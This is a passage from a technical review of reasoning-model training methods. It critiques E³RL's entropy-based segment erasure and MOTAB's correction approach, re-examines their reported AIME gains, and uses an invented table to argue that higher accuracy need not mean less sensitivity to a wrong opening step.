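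Another result offered as evidence that MOTAB resolves both biases is that, with a strict threshold, the student's and teacher's probabilities almost coincide along the training texts. But the threshold removes steps to which the teacher assigns low probability, so some agreement is guaranteed. The result also doesn't show how the trained student behaves when it generates text on its own.

### Erasing and rewriting a segment

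MOTAB leaves the mistake in the training text and adds a correction, whereas E³RL, a method by Wang, An and colleagues, deletes the suspect passage. E³RL divides an answer into segments, typically eight of 1,024 tokens, and gives each an uncertainty score that combines the average next-token entropy, how sharply it changes, and its highest value. If a segment's score is too high compared with other answers to the same question, the software erases the segment and the model tries again from the same prefix. The threshold rises with each attempt, and after five erasures the software accepts the next attempt regardless of its score. The model then trains with a version of GRPO that divides the final reward among the segments.

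Qwen3-8B trained with the paper's method scored 44.8 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 39.9 percent with GRPO and 41.4 percent with DAPO, the best of the other methods. The paper claims a 6.5 percent improvement over earlier methods across seven mathematics tests, but that figure is relative to SAPO. DAPO did better than SAPO at this model size, and the relative improvement over DAPO is about 4.3 percent, or 2.4 percentage points.

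Allowing five erasures instead of one raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.3 to 57.5 percent, though some of this gain may come from the extra computation, since more erasures mean generating more text. With the total length unchanged, 16 segments of 512 tokens gave 58.3 percent, compared with 54.3 percent for two segments of 4,096. This fits the idea that it helps to intervene before a bad passage grows long.

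High entropy is an imperfect sign of a mistake, however. A model can be confidently wrong, and it can be uncertain because several continuations are good. Suppose it chooses a familiar approach 60 percent of the time and an unusual one 40 percent of the time. If segments with the familiar approach always pass the uncertainty test and those with the unusual approach pass half the time, then with unlimited attempts the familiar approach would make up $0.6/(0.6 + 0.2)$, or 75 percent, of the accepted segments, whether or not it works better.

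The paper's title refers to the claim that small early disturbances grow exponentially. The paper measures a disturbance as the gap in log-probability between the most likely token and the sampled one, then sums these gaps. But a perfect model would also have such gaps. If three good words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sampling correctly among them produces an average gap of 0.34 nats, or 34 nats over 100 such choices. The sum measures how far sampling departs from greedy decoding, so it can be large even when nothing has gone wrong.

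### Accuracy and sensitivity to the opening

Better accuracy after any of these methods does not by itself mean that the answer depends less on how it begins. In this invented example, two training methods raise a student's accuracy by the same amount:

| | Answers with a wrong first step | Correct after a right first step | Correct after a wrong first step | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
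| Before training | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| After method 1 | 10% | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| After method 2 | 50% | 80% | 72% | 76% |

Method 1 teaches the student to avoid wrong first steps, but when one occurs, it still lowers the score by 40 points. Method 2 leaves wrong first steps just as common, but each lowers the score by 8 points instead of 40. Accumulated error can be misleading in the same way, because it falls when a student enters bad prefixes less often, even if the student handles them no better.

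An experimenter could tell the two apart by putting the same right and wrong first steps into the student's answers before and after training, and comparing how much accuracy depends on them. Nam and colleagues came close to this when they trained models with planted wrong answers. They tested the models on histories whose mistakes they had chosen, and training usually raised accuracy after those mistakes. Thinking models resisted wrong totals in the running-sum task, but this is weaker evidence about training because the software also deleted their earlier reasoning.

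If the student was distilled, its teacher needs the same test. If the teacher's accuracy also drops by 20 points after the wrong first step, a student that matches it perfectly will show the same drop. On-policy distillation can reduce the student's sensitivity to the teacher's level, but it does not train the student to go lower.
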